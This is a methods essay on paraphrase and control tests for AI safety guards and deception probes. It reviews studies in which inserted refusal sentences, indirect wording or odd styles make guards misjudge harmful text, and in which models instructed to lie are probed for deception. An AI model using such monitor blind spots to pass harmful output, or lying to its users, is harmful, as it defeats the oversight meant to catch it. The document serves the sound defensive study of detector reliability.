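A detector can give erratic scores to unusual text without depending on any particular cue. Pinneri and Louizos also rewrote answers in four odd styles, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Granite Guardian 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of the answers it had confidently rated safe, compared with 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate rose from 0.25% to 6.5%. These guards are unlikely to have learned a specific rule for a style like pirate talk. The odd styles may also have changed the tone or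 meaning of some answers, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tests whether the filters on image generators penalise prompts written in dialect. As a control, the researchers add random typos to standard English prompts until the embeddings shift as much as they do when the prompts are rewritten in dialect. If the typos changed as many verdicts as the dialect, unfamiliar text would be enough to explain the changes. In a test of discourse markers, the neutral paraphrase serves as this control.

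The evidence for a shortcut is strongest when changing the cue shifts the verdict in a consistent direction, and more often than a control edit of similar size does. The inserted refusals that Feng and colleagues tested on WildGuard meet this standard. The evidence that explicitness is a shortcut is strong for Qwen3Guard, because the steering experiment and the rewrites gave consistent results, but weaker for the other guards, which Karne did not steer.

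A shortcut should also affect harmless text, which has no harmful aim for softer wording to hide. Karne tested Qwen3Guard on 2,000 harmless prompts, and it flagged 1.4% in their original wording and 0.6% in indirect wording. The drop is in the expected direction but amounts to only about 16 prompts.

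## What does survival under rewording establish about a signal?

If a detector still flags texts after a rewriter removes certain words, this proves only that the detector did not need those words to flag these texts under this kind of rewriting. For example, the judge of strained coherence kept its flag on all eight reworded runs, so it could flag those eight without the markers the rewriter had removed. This result does not show what the judge was responding to instead.

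Even the claim about the markers may not extend beyond these texts. A detector could flag a blatant conflict without "however" but flag a subtle one only when the word is present.

### What a faithful rewrite leaves in place

Because a good paraphrase changes little apart from the cue, every other feature of the text remains available to the detector. The strained-coherence judge could have been responding to any of these:

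- other wording, such as technical terms or substitutes for the deleted markers
- length, since the runs with more reasoning failed far more often
- topic, if some kinds of task attract flags
- task difficulty, which can produce both conflicts and failures
- structure, such as repeated attempts at the same command
- a close correlate of the construct, such as admitting a conflict, whether or not the agent goes on to resolve it

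Better paraphrasing doesn't help with this. A careless rewrite that halved each text's length would at least have tested whether length mattered, although nobody could have separated the effect of length from that of the markers.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how two explanations of a probe's accuracy can become indistinguishable. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but reverse it for a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from the model's activations. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will output the opposite of the true bit.

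Both outcomes occurred with Llama-3.1-8B. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally trials, the first under one system prompt and the second under another. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials under the second prompt. On the same set of rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the second had 0.080. More ally trials could not have revealed this difference, because the two explanations predict the same answer on every ally trial.

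When a text describes an ignored conflict on a hard task, a paraphrase test cannot show whether a detector is responding to the conflict or to the difficulty. Rewording preserves both, so a detector of either one should still flag the text. To tell which one the detector responds to, a tester needs texts that contain only one of them.

### How strong is the evidence from eight out of eight?

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a detector that responds to content would keep each flag with probability 0.95 after rewording, and one that depends on markers would keep it with probability 0.7. If the texts are independent, the probabilities of keeping all eight flags are:

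- content detector: 0.95^8 = 0.663
- marker-dependent detector: 0.7^8 = 0.058

The likelihood ratio is about 11.5 to 1 in favour of the content detector, which is fairly strong evidence from only eight texts. But a detector of task difficulty would also keep its flags, because rewording doesn't make a task easier. If it also keeps each flag with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio between content and difficulty is 1, so the result favours neither.

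If the three explanations were equally likely before the test, the probabilities of content and difficulty would each rise from 33% to 48%, and the probability of dependence on markers would fall to 4%. Even 800 surviving flags instead of eight would not make content more likely than difficulty.

The 11.5 figure depends heavily on the assumed 0.7, which nobody has measured for the strained-coherence judge. The next table keeps the content detector at 0.95 and varies the judge's value.

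| Chance that a marker-dependent detector keeps each flag | Ratio in favour of content after eight out of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 11.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 170 to 1 |
| 0.3 | about 10,000 to 1 |

A marker-dependent detector could easily keep 90% of its flags if the originals contained few markers or the rewriter left substitutes in place. The test would then provide almost no evidence, so it is important to count the markers before and after rewording. Losing one flag also makes a large difference. With the original figures of 0.95 and 0.7, keeping seven flags out of eight would give a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

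### Probes that withstand a change of style

Deception probes, for example, can handle new wording and still may not measure deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had four sizes of Gemma 3 answer 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Kumar then trained a probe for each model to distinguish the two sets of answers using the activations at each answer's last token.

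The probes were almost perfect on new answers of the same kind. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style.

| Model size | AUROC, ordinary answers | Average AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

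The models wrote new answers instead of paraphrasing old ones, so the content may have changed along with the style. Still, a probe that had been perfect on the 27B model did no better than chance on the new answers.

Kumar next trained probes for two of the models on ordinary answers plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Varied training explains only part of this result, because probes trained only on ordinary answers already scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four styles in this second experiment. Kumar explains that the 27B probe now used a different layer, which suggests that the layer mattered more than the varied training. The 4B probe also did better than before, and Kumar doesn't explain why.

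The style-trained probes pass a demanding test of wording, but so would a probe that had learned to recognise the effect of the model's instructions. Every deceptive answer, in every style, followed the instruction "Deliberately give a false answer", and every honest one followed an instruction to answer honestly.

Another of Kumar's results makes this a serious possibility. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had tried to lie and failed, or had not tried. On ordinary answers, the 4B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones. For the 27B model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. A detector of false statements should have been much worse at distinguishing failed lies from honest answers.

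Kumar concludes that the probes detect the circumstances created by a deceptive prompt, though an intention to deceive could produce the same result. Detecting either might help an operator who wants to know whether someone has told a model to lie, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is false.

The comparison isn't perfect, because software counted a lie as successful whenever it didn't find the reference answer in the text. In one published example, the model said that a musical was set during World War II, and the software counted this as a successful lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Such errors make the two groups more alike than they should be, but it would take a great many of them to explain nearly identical scores.

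Kumar's results imply that a word-count classifier trained on the text of the answers had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, so the vocabulary of the answers doesn't explain the probes' success. Like paraphrasing, this test removes a rival explanation but cannot show whether the instruction caused that success.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also found that instructions affect probe performance more than the statements that follow them. They trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts the model stated, the layer, and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The result is also consistent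 with probes that track features of the instructions themselves.

### Keeping the words and removing the lie

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did something close to the reverse of a paraphrase test by putting false statements in situations where nobody was trying to deceive. In one example, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student with late homework and recites "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week," which was a lie in the original role-play.

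Two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained in 2025 to detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B were tested on answers that were all honest in context, so every flag was a false positive. The false positive rates were between 87% and 100% when the model recited a line, spoke sarcastically or played a game of giving only wrong answers. They were below 36% when it paraphrased or translated a deceptive line. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%.

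Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes may be detecting role-play, false information or the topic of deception. The lower rates for paraphrase and translation could be due to the model's commentary rather than the harmlessness of the task. In the published examples, the model comments on the paraphrase or translation before and after giving it. Because the probe's score is an average over the whole answer, a few honest sentences could lower it.

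von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined role-play on a larger scale. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them factual answers from an ordinary assistant and half false answers from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this collection the system prompt gives the label away, since every false answer follows a character's prompt. The researchers therefore built a control in which the true and false answers both follow the same character's prompt.

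They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience to an instruction. For example, a user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", is in round brackets, and the wrong one, "[11]", is in the requested form. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones with Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

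| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

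The first two probes appeared to work only when the prompt revealed the answer. The fourth did well on the shared prompt but failed the obedience test almost completely, so passing one control did not mean it would pass the next. The new probe did well throughout, but its training data included examples in which the true answer broke an instruction, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising.

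Some of the low scores depend on how the researchers define a lie. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model was asked to play a flat-earther. A probe for intentional deception could reasonably classify that role-play as honest. The definition doesn't explain the failures on the arithmetic questions, which involve no role-play.

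### Surviving paraphrase by following vocabulary

A feature of wording can survive rewording. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, studied a classifier that labels text as written by a person or by a machine. It is not a safety classifier in the usual sense, but the same test logic applies. They asked the language model Mistral-7B to rewrite machine-written texts three times to make them sound more human. The classifier still labelled 95% of them as machine-written.

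Creanga and Dinu argue that the classifier mostly relies on lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, although that result alone might suggest that it recognises something deeper than word choice. They measured lexical diversity as the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs. Human texts averaged 0.572, the machine-written originals 0.766 and the rewrites 0.924. The rewriting had replaced individual words and moved the texts further from human writing on this measure.

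The classifier's mistakes suggest the same thing. It labelled 76.3% of formal abstracts by human scientists as machine-written. When Mistral wrote new texts as if for a five-year-old, the few that the classifier labelled human all had a diversity below 0.50. One of them repeated a simple sentence pattern about animals eating each other. The researchers also searched 50 texts for word substitutions that would lower the classifier's score, and found none worth making in 49 of them. The classifier may still have relied on the overall mix of words, even though no single word was necessary for its verdict.

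The evidence for diversity is an association in one classifier, and some of it is weak. The average score fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9491 during the rewriting, while diversity rose. Length may explain part of that rise, because diversity tends to be higher in short texts, which have less room to repeat a verb, and the rewrites averaged 18 verbs compared with 50 in other machine-written texts. The classifier also had an AUROC of 1.000 within each of five kinds of writing, including scientific abstracts. If it ranks machine-written abstracts above human ones that reliably, it must be using more than formality, and much of its false positive problem comes from the threshold.

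The study shows why the kind of rewriting matters. Mistral's rewrites increased the variety of words, so a test made only of such rewrites could not have revealed that the classifier fails on plain, repetitive text.

### The case for taking survival seriously

A paraphrase test is still useful. With a few rewrites and reruns, the strained-coherence test made it much less likely that the judge was only spotting words such as "however", which was a serious rival explanation. Few experiments in this field take so little effort, and if the detector had lost most of its flags, researchers could have avoided further work on it.

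Gupta and colleagues, who are critical of much research in this area, recommend testing whether a result holds across paraphrases and other variations. They argue that a result that holds is more likely to reflect a stable property than a fragile artefact. A stable signal can be useful before anyone knows exactly what it measures. For example, an operator who only wants to stop runs that are likely to fail could use a detector that tracks task difficulty, but would be wrong to report that the agents it flags were ignoring conflicts.

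Several tests can also narrow the possible explanations for a result if each rules out a different one. Kumar tested whether probes detect a model's uncertainty about its next word instead of deception, since earlier research had linked lying to greater uncertainty. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, removing everything related to this uncertainty lowered the probes' AUROC by at most 0.004. This finding and the word counter's poor result leave fewer explanations for the probes' success, and the effect of the instruction is the clearest one to test next.

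A calculation shows how quickly ruling out rival explanations can strengthen the case that a detector responds to the construct. It starts with five equally likely explanations for the detector's flags: the construct and four rivals. Each test makes one rival 11.5 times less likely relative to the other explanations, whose odds relative to one another stay the same. The last column adds a fifth rival, equally likely at the start, that no test addresses.

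| Different rivals tested | Probability of the construct, four rivals | Probability of the construct, with a fifth rival left untested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 24% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% |
| 3 | 44% | 31% |
| 4 | 74% | 43% |

A single test raises the probability only a little, and most of the gain comes from the last tests, when few rivals remain. Repeating the same test doesn't produce this gain. A thousand more paraphrases without markers could raise the probability in the second row of the middle column only to 25%, because they wouldn't test the other three rivals. The probability in the last column can never exceed 50%, however strong the tests of the other rivals are.

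Untested rival explanations also cause problems in practice. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three specific rivals: obedience, agreement with a character's beliefs, and how likely the model was to give the answer. On the model Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. Something other than the three rivals was distorting its scores, and the researchers say there are probably more confounders to find.

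### Which test addresses which rival?

Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to write down two to five other plausible explanations before they start. A tester can then choose a test for each, as in this table for a detector of ignored conflicts.

| Rival explanation | Further test | Result that would count against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Length, topic or task difficulty | Matched controls | The detector flags runs that ignore a conflict, but not equally long runs on the same task that resolve one |
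| Admitting a conflict, whatever happens next | Content removal | The flag disappears when the agent resolves the conflict it has admitted |
| Something outside the written definition | Human labels | People who apply the definition agree with the detector |
| The writing habits of one model | Runs by other models | The detector works equally well on models that write differently |
| Markers as the source of the detector's predictions | Outcomes recomputed on reworded texts | Flags predict failure as well as before |

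Matched controls are the best way to test whether a detector is responding to task difficulty instead of content. If an agent attempts the same task many times, the task is equally hard each time, but only some of the runs will contain an ignored conflict. Suppose a tester finds eight runs on hard tasks in which the agent resolved its conflict. If a content detector would wrongly flag 10% of such runs and a difficulty detector 50%, the chance of no flags is 0.43 for the content detector and 0.004 for the difficulty detector. That result would favour content by about 110 to 1. Eight flags that survived rewording could not separate these two explanations.

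Content removal can be very precise because the definition Pandya and colleagues use depends on the agent's reasons as well as its actions. A patch resolves the conflict if the agent supports it with technical reasoning, but not if its only purpose is to make the contradiction disappear. A tester could therefore leave every command unchanged and add one sentence of sound argument. A detector that follows the definition should then drop its flag, while one that reacts to the admission, the topic or the difficulty should keep it. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another copy would show whether the extra text alone had an effect.

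Human labels, unlike rewording tests, can show whether the flagged texts are examples of the construct. The readers also need to see unflagged texts to find the cases the detector missed. But agreement with the readers doesn't show what the detector responds to. If most long runs in the sample contain ignored conflicts, a detector that only measures length will often agree with the readers, so the labels are most useful on matched controls.

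Testing a detector on runs by other models can reveal that it depends on one model's habits, such as writing "wait" before each change of plan. Such tests are less useful for revealing that it depends on task difficulty, because a task that is hard for one model is often hard for another. The strained-coherence judge had weaker results on the Gemma agent, which is a reason to test on several more models.

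The last test in the table matters because the main argument for using the judge is that its flags predict failure. Rewording only the flagged runs can't test this, because it leaves no unflagged runs to compare them with. A tester would have to reword all 44 runs, rerun both the judge and the word counter, and recompute each method's gap in failure rates between flagged and unflagged runs. If the word counter's gap shrank and the judge's did not, the judge's predictions would not depend on the markers. They could still depend on difficulty, because hard tasks fail more often however the agent describes them.

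## What happens when a detector is trained to ignore wording?

Developers can use paraphrases to train a detector as well as to test it. This training usually makes verdicts more consistent across wordings, but the detector can also learn a new shortcut, which testing with more paraphrases of the same kind may not reveal.

### One target for every wording

Consistency training teaches a detector to give a text and its paraphrases the same score. Pinneri and Louizos have a guard score every wording of an answer, calculate one target from those scores, and adjust the guard to reduce the average distance from the target:

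loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the safety scores of the n wordings, and t is the target. If three wordings score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the target is 0.8, the loss is (0.1 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.17.

The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. As a result, the loss doesn't correct a guard that is wrong about most wordings, and it would be zero for a guard that gave every text the same score. If a guard rates four wordings of a harmful answer safe and the fifth unsafe, training will tend to push its rating of the fifth toward safe.

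The choice of target therefore matters. Pinneri and Louizos compare the mean, the median and a "skew-aware" target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few wordings look much safer than the rest, the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile of the scores. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the spread is roughly even, it is about the 40th. These invented scores show the difference:

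| Safety scores of five wordings | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The skew-aware target is the most cautious of the three in the first row and the least cautious in the second. In the second row, it trains the guard to ignore the one wording that looked unsafe.

The next table gives average results for the three larger and three smaller guards. The flip rates are for originals with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. The accuracy changes are relative to each guard's accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

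| Target | Flip rate, larger guards | Accuracy, larger guards | Flip rate, smaller guards | Accuracy, smaller guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.3% | – | 59.0% | – |
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.7% | 3.2% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | −0.6% | 12.0% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.8% | 31.7% | +2.4% |

The mean target reduced flips the most, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe". Some guards trained this way no longer rated anything confidently unsafe. The skew-aware target reduced flips less but was the only target to raise average accuracy. The comparison is approximate, because the paper's separate results for the three larger guards average 39.7% with the skew-aware target, not 28.7%.

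The skew-aware target raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Pinneri and Louizos take the gain as evidence that training changed what the guards had learned. A simpler explanation is that training made some overly lenient guards stricter. In one published example, Llama Guard 3 8B scored a disparaging sentence about women in computer science at 0.94 and its paraphrase at 0.90 before training, and at 0.44 and 0.40 afterward. The guard now rates both unsafe, which is probably an improvement, but the two scores were already close before training. To test this explanation, the researchers could adjust the untrained guard's threshold until it flags as many texts as the trained one, then compare the two guards' accuracy.

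### Did verdicts become steadier overall?

Pinneri and Louizos report that the average flip rate fell by about 58%. This average again weights the three confidence bands equally, although nearly all the originals were in the safest one. When they divide the originals at the 0.5 threshold instead, the flip rate for unsafe originals fell in all six guards, but the rate for safe originals rose in five. For ShieldGemma 2B, the rate fell from 63.6% to 33.8% for unsafe originals and rose from 0.8% to 3.6% for safe ones. If the guard rated 1,600 originals safe, that rise would mean about 44 more flips. It may have had as few as 28 flips among its unsafe originals before training, so total flips could have increased.

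The claim that the training generalises to unseen styles has the same weakness. The table shows flip rates before and after training for the four odd styles, such as pirate talk, which Pinneri and Louizos did not use in training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe originals | Middling originals | Confidently safe originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
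| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |

Fourteen of the 18 rates fell, including all three for each ShieldGemma guard and for the smaller Granite Guardian. But three of the four increases were for confidently safe originals, which were probably by far the largest group, so the two Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian may have changed more verdicts after training than before.

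Training can also bring the scores of two paraphrases closer together without giving them the same verdict. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a score of 0.21 to a sentence opposing the display of a foreign flag and 0.85 to its pirate-style paraphrase. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.12, but the two versions still got different verdicts.

### Training on indirect, direct and blunt requests

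Karne gave each training request a fixed label, safe or unsafe, instead of deriving a target from the guard's own scores. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing, so no wording of a test request appeared in training. Karne also trained each version on harmless requests and reset its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts.

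The first results column below covers the 105 test requests that the chatbot Gemma had answered when they were phrased indirectly. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words. The last column shows the share of harmful requests caught, averaged over 24 outside test sets.

| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest requests flagged | Outside harmful requests caught |
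|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of explicitness | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |

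Training the guard on the harmful requests at all three levels, instead of in their original wording, raised the share it caught from 42% to 98%, but it also flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect requests. In this training data, indirect wording appeared almost only in harmful requests, so the guard could use it as a sign of harm.

Karne then rewrote the harmless training requests at the same three levels. False alarms on harmless indirect requests fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones. Its average on the outside sets fell from 64% to 55%, perhaps because it had earlier caught some requests by treating indirect wording as dangerous. A change of threshold alone would not explain the improvement over the untrained guard, which caught only 68% of the test requests even at a 10% false positive rate.

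### How extra harmless examples created a new shortcut

Karne added 1,350 of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-looking requests to the harmful requests in their original wording, which is a natural way to reduce false alarms. The guard then caught only 4% of the indirect harmful requests.

This happened because very few of Karne's original harmful requests were indirect, whereas OR-Bench requests are typically indirect, touch on harmful subjects and carry a safe label. The guard could therefore reduce its training loss by treating indirect wording on a dangerous subject as a sign of safety. It had learned the opposite shortcut from the harmful requests at three levels, but both shortcuts came from a style that appeared mostly under one label.

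Alarming vocabulary caused a similar problem. Even training on the original harmful requests raised false alarms on XSTest from 0.4% to 13.7%, because the harmless training requests rarely contained alarming words. Karne reduced false alarms to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with such words at all three levels and penalising changes to the original guard's scores on harmless text. This version caught 88% of the indirect harmful requests, but it caught fewer outside requests that used persuasion (23%) than the version trained on harmful and harmless requests at three levels (36%).

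The pattern was stronger in Llama Guard 3. Training on harmful requests at three levels raised the share of harmful indirect requests it caught from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests at the same levels to the training data cut this to 1.3%, though the model still flagged 30% of XSTest prompts.

The source of the harmless requests also matters. Karne took most of them from WildChat, the same collection of chats used to set the thresholds. In an earlier attempt with harmless prompts from another collection, every trained guard needed a threshold above 0.99, and the one trained on the original wordings did worse than the untrained guard. An operator whose traffic differs from the training data may therefore see smaller gains.

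### Switching off the parts behind the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut that makes a harmful response look safe to the guards when someone adds a refusal. Without changing the guards' weights, they searched for attention heads and neurons (small units within a model's layers) to switch off.

The search gives every unit an on-off switch and has three aims:

1. The units left on should reproduce the guard's normal outputs on ordinary refusals and compliant responses.
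2. The units switched off should, when used without the others, reproduce the mistakes that added refusals cause.
3. The search should switch off as few units as possible.

For most guards, Feng and colleagues used 300 mistakes caused by refusals at the start of a response, plus 150 ordinary examples. They then permanently switched off 0.7% to 8.6% of the units, depending on the guard. The table shows the average detection failure rate across seven guards before and after the units were switched off.

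| Test set | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's test set | 16.4% → 3.4% | 7.7% → 2.3% | 12.2% → 2.8% |
| Aegis2 | 20.4% → 4.1% | 19.7% → 5.2% | 25.3% → 6.3% |
| BeaverTails | 17.0% → 4.0% | 16.8% → 4.2% | 18.3% → 4.3% |

The search used only refusals at the start of responses from WildGuard's training data, but the improvement carried over to other positions and datasets. The five guards that label refusals could still recognise genuine ones, with average recall falling only from 98.9% to 96.9%.

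Part of the improvement may come from guards becoming more likely to flag any text. Llama Guard 3 1B's failure rate at the start fell from 18.1% to 0.4%, well below the 4.6% that unrelated sentences had caused before the change. Its published scores imply that its false alarms on the same test set rose from 79 to 168 out of 1,406 harmless responses. WildGuard's false alarms rose less, from 29 to 47, while its failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%.

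A guard can also have a low failure rate even though it misses most harmful responses. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, adding a refusal to the start of a response never changed a correct verdict. But the guard now caught only 30% of harmful responses, down from 67%, so there were far fewer correct verdicts that a refusal could change.

Feng and colleagues tested the altered guards only with the three refusal sentences used in the search. They had tried other phrasings on the original guards but report no such results for the altered ones. The improvement carries over to new texts and positions, but nobody has shown that it extends to new ways of refusing.

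### Why the same test no longer gives independent evidence

A paraphrase test gives independent evidence when the developer has not trained the detector on that kind of paraphrase. After such training, a detector can pass because it responds to the content or because it has learned how the rewriter used in training changes a text. Both kinds of detector should do well on new texts from that rewriter.

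Karne used the same procedure to rewrite the training and test requests. The guard trained on harmful and harmless requests at three levels caught 89% of the indirect test requests, and adding OR-Bench to the training data raised this to 91%. But on outside requests that used persuasion, adding OR-Bench lowered the share caught from 36% to 3.5%. A tester who used only Karne's rewrites would have missed this drop.

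*Checking HateCheck* (2022) found a similar limit in hate speech detectors. It trained them on some of HateCheck's functional tests and held out others. The detectors improved on held-out tests that resembled the training tests, but got worse on classes of tests left out of training entirely and on ordinary hate speech data. The paraphrases used to test a detector should therefore differ in kind from those used to train it, because testing on new texts rewritten in the same way would probably overstate the improvement.

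Training on test material can still help diagnose the original problem. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes training a model on a small part of a difficult test set, then comparing its results on the difficult and ordinary test sets. If the model does well on both, its original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the difficult set, it may be unable to learn the task. If it gets worse on the ordinary set, the two sets may contain conflicting labels or cues. Qwen3Guard improved after training on 450 requests, which suggests that its problem with indirect wording came largely from a lack of variety in its original training data. The rise in false alarms on XSTest suggests that the new data also introduced a misleading cue.

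Paraphrases from an unrelated model would test a trained detector better, and human-written ones would be better still. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that their training and test texts may share traces of the paraphraser's style, and call for tests on human-written rewordings. Even success on new styles does not rule out other explanations, as was the case with Kumar's deception probes.

Sensitivity tests become more important too, because training for invariance can make a classifier ignore changes that matter, as Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Classifiers can also develop this fault without such training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues could change the content that determined the correct label in almost any image without changing a network's internal activations.

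Consistency training can teach a detector to ignore differences in meaning if the paraphrases are faulty. For example, if a training set treats "The backup finished" and "The backup may have finished" as equivalent, the loss rewards the detector for scoring them alike. Pinneri and Louizos's accuracy results partly address this concern, since their guards could still separate many safe responses from unsafe ones. But those responses differ in many ways, so a guard could do well on them and still miss a small change that reverses the correct verdict.

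A more direct test would use pairs of requests with the same indirect style and nearly the same words, where only one request in each pair is harmful. The guard should flag only the harmful one. The developer would need to avoid training on these pairs or using them to choose which version of the guard to release, because either use would make the test score a less independent measure.
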